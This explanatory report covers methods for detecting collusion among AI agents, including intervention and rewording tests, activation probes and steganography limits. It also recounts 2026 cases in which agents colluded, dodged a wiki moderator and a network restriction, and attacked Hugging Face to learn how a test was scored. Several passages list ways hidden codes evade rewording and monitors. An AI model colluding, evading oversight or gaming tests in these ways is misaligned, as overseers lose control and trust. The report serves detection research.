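The observer can estimate β if costs also differ within each city. Suppose a seller whose cost is $1 above its city's average charges $0.60 more than the city's average price, while a city whose average cost is $1 higher has prices $1.20 higher. The first comparison gives γ = 0.6. The second gives γ/(1 − β) = 1.2, so β is 0.5, and sellers appear to follow one another.

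That conclusion depends on the rule being right. Suppose sellers ignore each other's prices but respond to the average cost in their city, perhaps because it predicts what the wholesaler will charge them next month. If each seller charges 0.6 times its own cost plus 0.6 times the average cost, the observer will see exactly the same prices.

The observer also has to know which sellers each pricing program watches. Manski shows that someone who doesn't know how individuals form their reference groups cannot work it out from behaviour or tell whether any social influence exists. An auditor who guesses that a program watches every seller in its city, when it really watches two national chains, could find an influence that isn't there.

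Time lags may help, because if sellers respond to last week's average price, an observer who sees prices soon after a shock can watch the response spread. But the observer has to assume the right lag, and Manski found that researchers variously assumed no delay, a few years or a whole generation, usually without evidence. The lag may be easier to establish for software than for people, since a program's operator can look up how often it checks rivals' prices. Lags stop helping once the market has settled, because last week's average is then the same as this week's.

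The problem is also less severe when similar groups can settle on different outcomes, as they did in the naming game.

### Why friends act alike

Records of who follows whom are not enough to establish influence, as Shalizi and Thomas (2010) show in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. People tend to form ties with others who resemble them, which sociologists call *homophily*, and people who resemble each other may act alike without any influence. If Ben follows Ana and posts about kettles the day after she does, she may have influenced him, or they may already have had similar interests.

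"Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies" gives the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian. They may both love danger, and have become friends on roller-coasters for that reason. Or the bridge may be collapsing, which would make jumping sensible. Holding Joey back would help to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey's jump influences Ian.

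Suppose half of all accounts are kettle enthusiasts, who post about kettles on 60% of days, and the other half post about them on 20% of days. Accounts follow only others of their own kind and never influence each other. If Ana posts about kettles on Monday, there is a 75% chance that she is an enthusiast. Ben follows her, so he is the same kind of account, and his chance of posting about kettles on Tuesday is 50%. If Ana does not post about them on Monday, his chance is 33%. Ana's posts therefore predict Ben's later ones even though they don't influence his.

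Accounting for Ben's own recent behaviour only partly solves the problem. If he posted on Monday, his chance of posting on Tuesday is 56% when Ana also posted that Monday and 44% when she did not. With months of Ben's posts, an analyst could be almost certain which kind of account he is, and the gap would almost disappear. But real traits are more complex than this one, and they may change.

Researchers have also looked for influence in one-way ties. If Ben follows Ana but Ana doesn't follow Ben, influence should travel only from Ana to Ben, whereas similarity seems to work equally in both directions. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used this argument in a 2007 study that reported that obesity spread among friends. Shalizi and Thomas tested the argument on 5,000 simulated networks, each with 400 people who never influenced one another. Each person named one friend, preferring people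 whose hidden trait was close to the middle of the range. The difference in apparent influence between the two directions had the same sign in about 77% of the simulations, compared with the 50% expected if direction made no difference. This happened because the people whom others named as friends had systematically different traits from the people who named them.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because influence can make a trait look like a cause. In another simulation, people in two loosely connected clusters began with random choices and then repeatedly copied their neighbours. After a while, a person's cluster predicted their choice, although the trait that separated the clusters had no direct effect on it. The association reversed during a single run. Similarly, AI agents built on one model might read mostly each other's posts and settle on a phrase together. An observer could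 then conclude that the model prefers that phrase, and might subtract the coordination as a harmless habit.

### Assumptions that restore identification

To separate influence from similarity, an observer needs information that the posts and ties don't contain. The following assumptions would help in the case of Ana and Ben.

| Added assumption | What it establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
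| Ana posted first | Ben's post did not cause hers | A shared trait, event or script could explain both posts |
| The observer has measured every shared cause of their posts | Any link that remains must come from influence | The observer may have missed a cause |
| The observer has measured every trait that led Ben to follow Ana | The tie no longer provides hidden information about Ben | A news event could still prompt both accounts |

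Shalizi and Thomas show that it is enough to measure either the hidden traits that affect behaviour or those that affect ties. With people, measuring even one of these sets is very difficult. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two students who become friends because both are injured, and whose injuries also cause them to gain weight. A researcher who did not ask about injuries would think that the weight gain had spread from one to the other. According to the paper, accounting for every such trait is generally impossible unless researchers have a great deal of control over how they collect the data.

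Developers of AI agents sometimes do have that control, and a platform may know the exact rule for which posts each agent sees. Developers can also randomize inputs, so they don't need to measure every possible cause.

Shalizi and Thomas also discuss ways to learn something from incomplete data, such as comparing Ana with a third account that is just as similar to Ben but cannot influence him. If Ana's posts predict Ben's better than the third account's do, the difference probably comes from influence. With language models, the third account could be a copy of Ana's agent with the same instructions, whose posts Ben cannot see.

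Another approach ignores who follows whom. The analyst repeatedly divides the accounts at random into two halves and checks whether one half's past behaviour helps to predict the other half's next actions. Averaged over many divisions, past behaviour should help only if there is influence, because the analyst has not selected pairs for their similarity. Shalizi and Thomas warn that the test may detect very little in practice. It also assumes that accounts affect one another only through visible behaviour, which private messages could violate. A news story that reached some accounts before others could also look like influence.

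When no assumption is convincing enough to settle the matter, an observer may still be able to put limits on the answer. Manski recommends starting with what can be concluded from the data alone and then adding assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see which assumptions each conclusion depends on. An investigator might then report that at most a fifth of the matching posts came from copying.

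### Messages that look ordinary

Reading agents' messages may not reveal whether they are coordinating, because the agents could be using *steganography*, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) proposes a definition of security for this practice. It follows from the definition that if messages with hidden content have exactly the same probability distribution as innocent ones, nobody who reads only the messages can detect the difference better than by chance.

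The result requires the distributions to match exactly. If they differ even slightly, evidence can build up over many messages, although an observer needs a good model of innocent messages to use it. The result also covers only the messages. If agents use hidden information to choose their bids or posts, those choices may still depend on one another, and an observer could find that dependence by comparing the choices, without decoding any messages.

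## What do interventions and access to messages or internals add?

An *intervention* is a change that an observer makes to an agent's inputs, messages or partners to see what else changes. Observers can often use interventions to distinguish between explanations that fit the original outputs equally well.

A shared signal, private instructions or copying could each explain why the two accounts always cast the same vote on kettle reviews, and their voting record alone can't distinguish these explanations. But an investigator could toss a coin before each vote and either replace the first account's published vote with the result or instruct the first account to vote that way before it contacts anyone. The table shows how often the second account's vote would then match the coin.

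| Explanation | Investigator changes only the published vote | Investigator instructs the first account |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow a shared signal | 50% | 50% |
| The first privately tells the second | 50% | 100% |
| The second copies published votes | 100% | 100% |

The coin has no connection with the accounts' model, their task or the day's news, so none of these common causes can make the second account's votes match it.

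### One random bit

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether information passes from agent B to agent A. In each trial, the experimenter gives B a random bit, 0 or 1, hides it from A, and asks A a yes/no question. After 400 trials with each value, A has answered "yes" 50% of the time when B's bit was 0 and 62% of the time when it was 1. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 400 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 400) = 0.035,

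so the difference of 0.12 is about 3.4 standard errors. Chance would produce one at least that large in about 6 of every 10,000 such experiments.

Some information about the bit therefore reached A, though the mutual information between the bit and A's answer is only about 0.01 bits per trial. B may have sent A a message, A may have read B's public answers, or B may take longer to finish when its bit is 1, which would delay A's turn. The experimenter can block these routes one at a time and repeat the test. Even then, the result would not show that either agent intended to coordinate.

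Randomisation also helps with agents that learn, whose drifting behaviour causes false alarms in many tests. If the bit has no effect on A, every order of the bits was equally likely to occur with A's answers. A permutation test that shuffles the bits therefore has the intended false-alarm rate even if A's behaviour drifts during the experiment.

If A had answered "yes" equally often in both cases, the agents could still be coordinating. They may have agreed on all their answers beforehand and have no use for the bit. The effect may also be too small to see. The experimenter would need about 4,400 trials with each value of the bit for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points. Randomising something that a suspected plan would use works better. Two sellers colluding on prices might ignore a meaningless bit but react when one of them learns that its costs have risen.

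### Positive listening

When an observer can read the agents' messages, a message is the natural thing to vary. Lowe and colleagues (2019) developed this approach for agents that learn to communicate, and Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, adapted it to detect collusion. Lowe and colleagues distinguish *positive signalling*, in which an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, from *positive listening*, in which a message changes what another agent does. An agent can show positive signalling even if no other agent responds to its messages.

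They found that correlations between messages and actions can miss listening, so they measured it by changing the message and observing the listener's response. Their measure, the *causal influence of communication*, is

Σ P(m) P(a | m) log₂ [ P(a | m) / P(a) ],

where the sum runs over messages m and actions a. P(m) is the probability that the speaker would have sent m in that situation. The formula is the one for mutual information, but the experimenter finds P(a | m) by giving the listener message m, not by waiting for the speaker to send it.

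Suppose a seller says equally often that demand looks weak and that it looks steady. A rival lowers its price 80% of the time after a "weak" message and 20% of the time after a "steady" one. The causal influence is 0.28 bits per message. If the rival lowered its price 50% of the time after either message, the influence would be zero.

The replacement message has to be one the speaker would plausibly send. Lowe and colleagues advise against blanking messages, because a listener that has never received a blank may behave oddly just because the blank is unfamiliar.

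Positive listening is not by itself evidence of collusion, because any competitor might lower its price after reading that demand is weak. An investigator needs to know whether the listener responds to something in the message that only a partner would understand.

### Rewording a message

Suppose two sellers have agreed that a message beginning with S means "hold your price" and one beginning with L means "lower it". Everyone else would take "Sales are slow today" and "Low sales today" to mean the same thing. If an investigator replaces one message with the other, the seller receiving it should change its price, but a seller outside the agreement should not.

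Denamganaï turns this into a test that an investigator can run on stored records.

1. Take a logged prompt in which the suspected partner received the speaker's message.
2. Have a language model reword the message without changing its meaning.
3. Run the partner's model several times on each version, and record whether it lowers, holds, raises or withdraws its price.
4. Do the same with an outsider, which is a fresh copy of the partner's model. It has the same role and public history, but not the partner's private instructions, memory or notes.
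5. Subtract the outsider's response to the rewording from the partner's.

The response is the *total variation distance* between the two sets of actions:

½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where p(a) and q(a) are the shares of replies with action a before and after the rewording. If the partner holds its price in 90% of replies to the original and 30% of replies to the reworded version, and otherwise lowers it, the distance is 0.6. If the outsider holds its price 80% of the time in both cases, its distance is zero and the score is 0.6.

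Small samples make this distance too large. If an agent chose between two actions by tossing a coin, the distance between two sets of five replies would average about 0.25, even if the message stayed the same. Denamganaï therefore collects two sets of replies to the original message and subtracts the distance between them.

### Five kinds of market

Denamganaï tried the test in a simulated market where three sellers and three buyers traded for ten hours. Each seller could send the other sellers one message an hour. All the agents ran on DeepSeek's v4-flash model. In each market, one seller's messages came from a script of eight ordinary remarks, each with two versions, one beginning with S and the other with L. In the markets with a code, the private instructions of that seller's partner explained what the letters meant.

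There were ten markets of each kind, and the test used 40 hours from each. For comparison, another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, read the messages and judged whether the market contained collusion.

| Market | Partner's response minus outsider's (95% interval) | Flagged from the speaker's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
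| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, speaker openly states what it will do | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and secret code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Code and a stated intention: hours when they agree | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code and a stated intention: hours when they conflict | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

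The last two rows cover different hours in the same ten markets.

The test clearly separated markets with a code from those without one. In the first version, rewording changed the partner's actions by 0.615 and the outsider's by 0.000. That outsider did not have access to the partner's previous price, which might have explained the difference. Denamganaï repeated the test with an outsider that had it, and the score hardly changed (0.59).

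The result for openly stated intentions is the least secure of the three near-zero scores, because its interval only just reaches zero. A negative score would mean that the outsider reacted to the rewording more than the partner did, which would not lead to a false accusation. There is also only slight evidence that the outsider responded to the content of the stated intentions, with a measured response of 0.052 (interval 0.003 to 0.104). It raised its price in 89% of its replies to unchanged messages, which left little room for a response to show. Denamganaï therefore also compared each price with the listener's own usual price and found similar results.

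### Why the message monitors failed

The monitor that read only the speaker's messages could not have detected the code, because the script produced the same mix of remarks whether or not the letters meant anything. That failure is therefore weak evidence of how the monitor would do against a less careful speaker. The monitor also missed every market in which the speaker openly stated its intention, because one seller's plan doesn't look like an agreement when nobody else's messages are visible.

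Denamganaï sketches a proof of how little such a monitor can achieve when coded messages closely resemble innocent ones. Suppose a monitor sees one message of each kind and must pick out the coded one. If the relative entropy between the two kinds, a measure of how far their probability distributions differ, is at most ε, the monitor succeeds with a probability of at most

½ + √(ε/2).

With ε = 0.02, that is 60%.

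The monitor that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets in which nobody had instructions to collude, because sellers in those markets talked openly about price floors. It never identified the pair with the code. Denamganaï counts the nine flags as errors, but sellers who discuss a price floor with each other may be colluding without instructions. A court would probably give more weight to that discussion than to whether anyone had told the sellers to have it.

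### Codes that survive rewording

The partner-outsider test detects only collusion that uses a private code carried by wording. The sellers who shared a bonus but sent neutral messages scored near zero, although their incentives were aligned. Denamganaï also lists several kinds of code that the test could miss.

- *Codes based on meaning:* If remarks about shipping mean "hold" and remarks about the weather mean "lower", a faithful rewording leaves the code intact.
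- *Conventions built into the model:* The outsider is a copy of the partner's model. If that model already treats certain phrases as signals, both will respond and the score will shrink.
- *Codes spread over several messages:* The test changes only the latest message.
- *Messages with a signature:* Agents that expect the test could learn to ignore any message that lacks a secret mark.

A developer could detect and disrupt codes by rewording every message before delivery. Denamganaï reports that Roger and Greenblatt (2023) found that rewording limited the hiding schemes they built to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. But sellers need only one bit to choose between "hold" and "lower". Mathew and colleagues (2025) trained agents to pass a single bit through a rewording model, and the receiver decoded it correctly more than 90% of the time.

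The researcher supplied the code used in the experiment, so the scripted speaker never had to invent it. An investigator with these logs would hardly need the test, because the partner's instructions explained the code and its notes mentioned it in all 40 sampled hours. The test would be more useful for a convention that agents had learned in training and never written down, but this has not been tried. The test requires stored prompts and the ability to run the same model on edited versions of them. A developer usually has both, but a rival seller or an outside researcher usually has neither.

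### *Colosseum*: actions compared with text

Agents can also discuss a plan and then fail to carry it out. *Colosseum* measures collusion from actions as well as conversations. It uses cooperative tasks in which researchers can calculate how much each agent's choice contributes to the group's reward. In these tasks, agents divide up software work, schedule meetings, or move patients and supplies between hospital departments.

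As in the pricing audits, regret is what an agent could have gained by changing only its own choice. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected coalition. Suppose two of six agents are the suspected coalition and each has a regret of 1 point, while the other four have regrets of 2, 4, 5 and 5 points. The coalition advantage is 4 − 1 = 3 points.

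The researchers compared this measure with the language-model judge's 0-to-5 scores for the agents' messages. To validate the judge, three people rated 36 transcripts. The judge agreed with the human consensus about as well as an individual rater did, although the raters agreed less with one another when asked to identify plans to deceive or manipulate.

In the main experiment, the researchers tested 19 models by giving two agents a private channel and comparing the results with runs on the same problems without one. In one condition, the agents with the channel had only their ordinary instructions, and in the other, the researchers also told them to maximise their joint reward.

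| Change after adding a private channel | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The researchers say that most models show "unprompted collusion" because 11 of 19 gained an advantage with ordinary instructions. But about half would gain one by chance if the channel had no effect, and a fair coin lands heads at least 11 times in 19 tosses 32% of the time. The average gain across models was 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). The researchers accept in an appendix that the evidence for unprompted collusion is mainly in the messages, where the judge's score rose by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71).

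One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a significant advantage when the researchers increased its runs from 10 to 50. They had chosen it for the extra runs because its advantage was already large, so they treat the result as exploratory.

Even the increase in judge scores is hard to interpret. In one example, an agent with a private channel claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that its colleague take another to avoid duplicating work, which could be ordinary teamwork. The private channel also gave the two agents more opportunity to talk, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this extra communication from the effect of secrecy. A comparison with agents given an additional public channel would have been better.

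Among the 19 models, a larger increase in suspicious messages did not tend to come with a larger increase in coalition advantage. The correlation was −0.24 with ordinary instructions and −0.14 with instructions to favour the pair, and neither differed significantly from zero. Some agents planned to collude and then chose actions that didn't help them. In those cases, an investigator would overestimate the harm by relying on the messages and might miss the attempt by relying on the actions.

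Collusion can also go unnoticed in the group's overall performance. In the hospital task, the researchers told some agents to benefit their coalition without visibly harming the total result. When the coalition included the agent that distributed supplies, the hospital system did about as well as it did without collusion, but the coalition usually gained an advantage over the other agents.

Reading private messages can help prevent collusion as well as detect it. In another experiment, the researchers instructed pairs of agents to collude. A language model read their messages on a channel they expected to be private, and reported any suspicious coordination on the public board. This lowered the average coalition advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. The researchers ran the same 40 problems with and without the monitor, so the comparison is good evidence that exposure reduced the advantage.

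*Colosseum* needs a known reward for each agent and a list of suspected coalition members. Most real tasks have no agreed formula for an agent's contribution, and working out which agents to suspect is much of the problem.

### Reading the agents' activations

A developer can also examine a language model's *activations*, the internal numbers it produces as it processes text. A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses activations to predict something about the model, such as whether it is being deceptive. Rose and colleagues built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test whether probes can detect collusion in a group of models.

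The probes were trained on four-agent committees that discussed a decision and voted. In half of the runs, two agents had instructions to collude and a private channel for planning. Each probe learned a direction in the activations that separated colluders from honest agents, then scored each agent by how far its activations lay in that direction.

The researchers combined the scores in several ways. One method takes the highest score in the group. Another, Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.1, 1.9, 0.3 and −0.1, the highest is 2.1 and the split is 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. If some feature of the task raised all four scores to 2, the highest score would still look suspicious but the split would be zero. The split would also be zero if all four agents colluded equally.

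A third method, Activation Alignment, measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the scores. Hidden signals may change how agents process the conversation even when no individual agent looks deceptive.

The probes separated colluding from honest committees almost perfectly when the discussion had a new subject but the same format. Rose and colleagues then tested them on two harder sets of tasks. The first included sabotaged code reviews, stock manipulation and slanted news. In the second, agents played blackjack, and a card counter hid signals to a partner in ordinary table talk.

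The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Model | New tasks: Deception Split | New tasks: Activation Alignment | Blackjack: Deception Split | Blackjack: Activation Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
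| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

For every model, at least one method scored 0.99 or 1.00 on blackjack. A Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts caught only 11 of 20 colluding games, even after seeing examples from the probes' training data. But the best method differed between models and tasks, and a developer would have to choose one before knowing which runs were collusive. Rose and colleagues expected the best method to vary, because no known test is best for every size of colluding group and every strength of signal.

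### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

A detector can rank runs well and still produce too many false alarms. On the new tasks, Rose and colleagues report that their best method for Llama 3.1 70B caught 38% of colluding runs at a false-positive rate of 1%. At those rates, if one group in a thousand were colluding, only about 4% of flagged groups would be colluding. The 1% rate is also uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs. A single false alarm would have made the rate nearly 3%, so no honest run can have exceeded the threshold, and the true rate could be as high as 8%.

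On the new tasks, collusion was harder to detect in larger groups. With eight Qwen agents instead of four, Deception Split scored between 0.56 and 0.68, depending on how many agents colluded. It still scored 1.00 on blackjack.

Rose and colleagues suggest collecting evidence over many rounds. The observer starts with a total of 1 and after each round multiplies it by

probability of the round's data if agents collude / probability if they do not.

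If the agents are honest and the probabilities are correct, the total has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the observer continues. If each round's data were 1.5 times as likely under collusion, the total would pass 20 after eight rounds. An innocent habit missing from the model of honest behaviour would also push the total up every round. The researchers describe this procedure but leave large-scale tests to future work.

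The probes may detect the effect of instructions to collude rather than collusion itself, because only the colluders received such instructions. The researchers varied the scenarios to reduce this risk. A stricter control would give some honest agents a harmless secret to keep, such as a surprise party, and check whether the probes flagged them.

Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on agents that had not been told to collude. Two agents accepted or rejected each other's work over ten rounds, but a faulty length limit kept them from sending enough of it to check. The researchers labelled 229 of 480 rounds as collusive, meaning that at least one agent colluded. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best scored 0.73. A language model that read the agents' explanations found open talk of collusion in only two of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that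 some agents may have shown poor judgement instead of colluding. If so, the weak results might reflect incorrect labels as well as the probes' failure to recognise a different kind of collusion.

### Links between hidden states

*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* builds a graph of agents, similar to the account networks that researchers build from social media posts. The strength of the link between two agents is the mutual information between their hidden states (the activations inside each model). A group with strong links among its members and weak links to other agents is a possible coalition.

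Such a graph does not require examples of known collusion, so it may find arrangements that a trained probe would miss. But many of the problems with comparing outputs also apply to hidden states. Two agents that read the same document will have related activations even without any contact, so the observer still needs a null model that accounts for what they read. Hidden states contain thousands of numbers, which makes mutual information hard to estimate from a few rounds. A graph built from pairs can also miss a three-way rule such as exclusive-or.

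Access is the main practical obstacle for both methods, because an observer has to record activations from every agent during the interaction. A company that runs its own agents on openly available models can do this, and so can a developer that tests its models before release. A provider of a closed model can monitor its own model, but its customers cannot. If three sellers use models from three providers, no one can compare the agents' activations unless the providers share data.

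Agents might also learn to hide the signal. Rose and colleagues cite a study by Das and colleagues (2026), who told colluding agents that they were being monitored. NARCBench probes still generally ranked colluding runs above others, but the share caught at a fixed threshold could fall sharply. A developer who set the threshold using agents unaware of the monitoring could therefore miss many colluding agents that knew about it.

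## What evidence established coordination in real populations of AI agents?

Three cases from 2026 show what investigators can learn from different kinds of evidence. A researcher studying the forum Moltbook relied mainly on when agents posted. On a German wiki, outsiders could also read messages agents had left for one another. After agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigators read the agents' private records too.

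### Moltbook: posting times

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents only. Within days, its agents had founded a religion based on crustaceans and drafted manifestos against humanity. Some commentators thought the agents were organising themselves, but people could have told their agents what to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used 14 days of data to try to distinguish between these explanations.

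Agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes each agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. The agent then browses the site and decides whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts it would break the rhythm. The measure is the *coefficient of variation*:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval.

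If an agent's posts are 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours apart, the coefficient of variation (CoV) of those gaps is 0.18. If they are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours apart, the average gap is still four hours, but the CoV is 1.30. Li classed agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

Of the 55,932 agents, 9,838 had the five posts that Li required to classify an agent. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. Li also traced six widespread themes. Four appeared to have started with people, because the accounts that started them posted irregularly or the themes faded after the site restarted. The site's design had encouraged the fifth, and the origin of the sixth was unclear.

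The thresholds are hard to defend, because an agent can easily post irregularly without human help. If it wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its CoV is √(1 − p). It would score below 0.5 only if it posted on more than three quarters of its wake-ups. If it posted on half of them, it would score 0.71 and count as mixed.

Irregular decisions of this kind can't push the CoV above 1.0, but an interruption can. Nine intervals of 4 hours and one of 44 hours have a CoV of 1.5. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours during the study period after a security breach, so an analyst who included that interval could class a perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. Conversely, a person who prompts an agent on a timer would make it look autonomous. Li acknowledges that an agent's configured personality or technical faults could also disturb its timing.

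Li checked the timing method against the content of the posts and the Twitter accounts of the agents' owners. Neither had a significant association with posting regularity (p = 0.20 and 0.42). Li concludes that the signals capture separate aspects of human involvement. That may be right, but it means the content and account data don't support the timing method.

The main remaining check uses the Moltbook shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. (The second figure doesn't match the 54.8% above, so Li may have counted a different set of accounts.) The result suggests that irregular agents had more attentive owners, but an attentive owner does not necessarily write or request the posts. The comparison could also be partly circular, because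 an account that posted before and after the shutdown has a long gap in its record, which raises its CoV, while an account that never returned has no such gap.

Timing was stronger evidence for four accounts that produced 32% of all comments and acted within a second of one another. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. Agents that each wake every few hours are unlikely to act so close together so often by chance. A hosting service that woke many customers' agents at once could cause some of this overlap, but a single operator's script explains the volume better, and Li describes the accounts as a bot farm. As with synchronised accounts on other platforms, the timing is good evidence of common control, but it doesn't show that the agents planned anything among themselves.

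Li reports that the security firm Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected and learned from it that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that outsiders could post as any agent, so the name on a post didn't establish which agent had written it or whether a person had.

### DseWiki: messages between agents

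Between May and early July 2026, AI agents made about 17,000 edits to DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for software developers that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. The collusion.wiki researchers found some 18,000 posts across several sites and reconstructed deleted DseWiki pages from its edit history.

The agents were apparently answering timed questions about public statistics, usually five in a row. They had many minutes for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for each later one. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent could gain a lot of time by learning its next question in advance.

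Much of what happened could have a common cause. Agents built on one model might all have found the same wiki because they searched in the same way for a site they could write to. A reader made this argument on the forum LessWrong in response to collusion.wiki, and added that researchers had reproduced the search with a different model, Kimi K2. Matching answers would also be weak evidence of coordination, because two agents that look up tobacco use in the United States in 1990 should find the same published figure. The lists of useful links that agents began posting on 24 May could have been notes that each agent stored for itself.

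The messages that followed are harder to explain this way. From 16 June, agents asked one another for answers, pooled their results and shared guesses about later questions. A reply to another agent's request depends on what that agent wrote, so a shared task alone would not produce it. The agents also chose names that included words from their tasks and dates that helped to tell them apart, which would be of little use if they expected no readers.

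On 19 June, an agent noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a notice from that day telling readers which backup to try if the page disappeared. An agent keeping notes only for itself would have had little reason to post one.

The next day, one agent posted a way around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another reported that the method had worked. The short delay is weak evidence by itself, because agents made about 13,000 edits that week, an average of 18 every 14 minutes, and some edit would have followed quickly anyway. The stronger evidence is that the second agent was reporting on the first agent's method. Outsiders could not check whether it had carried out the method, but even a false report of success would be a response to another agent's advice.

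The evidence that agents reused answers has a similar gap. The researchers could read the requests and the answers offered, but not what each agent finally submitted. They could therefore show that agents tried to help one another, but not how much the help improved their results.

### Who ran the wiki agents?

A company can run thousands of agents that never exchange a message, so evidence about who operates the agents has to be judged separately from evidence that they coordinate.

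| Evidence about the operator | Why it is not conclusive alone |
|---|---|
| About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI | Anyone can choose such a name |
| 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, where OpenAI rents computers | Many other companies use Azure |
| Within minutes of many edits, addresses that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT's web-page reader opened the same pages | Customers use this tool too |
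| Visitors from addresses registered to OpenAI arrived on 21 June, and the agents almost stopped the next day | The visitors could have been reading about someone else's agents |

The figure for names comes from Fortune (2026) and the rest from collusion.wiki. Together, these clues strongly suggest some connection with OpenAI. The researchers considered whether the agents belonged to OpenAI or to a customer. They counted more than 3,700 names over six weeks, and activity on that scale would have been expensive for an outsider. They also thought that safeguards on OpenAI's public products would probably have blocked some of the agents' behaviour.

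Gestión's *Investigación* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson initially said the company was reviewing the findings and would not call the episode a hack, but did not confirm that the agents were OpenAI's. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company acknowledged the "wiki incident" on 5 September, the day after the researchers published, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki* notes that OpenAI confirmed only that its agents were responsible and did not comment on the details. The admission therefore established who ran the agents, but the case for coordination still depended on the agents' messages.

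The researchers believe that the wiki agents were probably a different group from the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI says the incidents are unrelated. The records fit this view. The wiki agents looked up statistics and had almost stopped by 22 June, apart from brief activity on 1 and 2 July. The agents in the attack had hacking tasks that began on 7 July, and they met on a message board inside OpenAI's systems. But the two groups may have used the same or related models. OpenAI researchers told the investigators of the Hugging Face attack that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. Similar behaviour in both places could have come from training, without any contact between the groups.

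The evidence in collusion.wiki does not include the agents' private reasoning, and it does not establish whether the agents were in training or taking a test. The wiki also kept no copy of some short edits. The number of agents is uncertain because an agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

These problems are worse on sites with fewer posts. Axios's *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new sites after the wiki report appeared. A later Fortune article (2026) mentions a chemistry wiki with nearly 30 edits and text-sharing sites where agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on Iowa cancer statistics. Those exchanges may be enough to show coordination, but linking them to the DseWiki group is harder because separate groups running on the same model could write in the same style.

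According to a news report carried by Euronext, OpenAI did not directly answer questions about how many sites its agents had used, but said its wider review had found nothing else as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face attack. Januschewsky (2026) writes in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that on 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis and sent its servers millions of requests. Many agents working separately could produce that much traffic, so it is not evidence of coordination unless there are also messages or other links between them.

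### Hugging Face: messages and private transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

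These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release.

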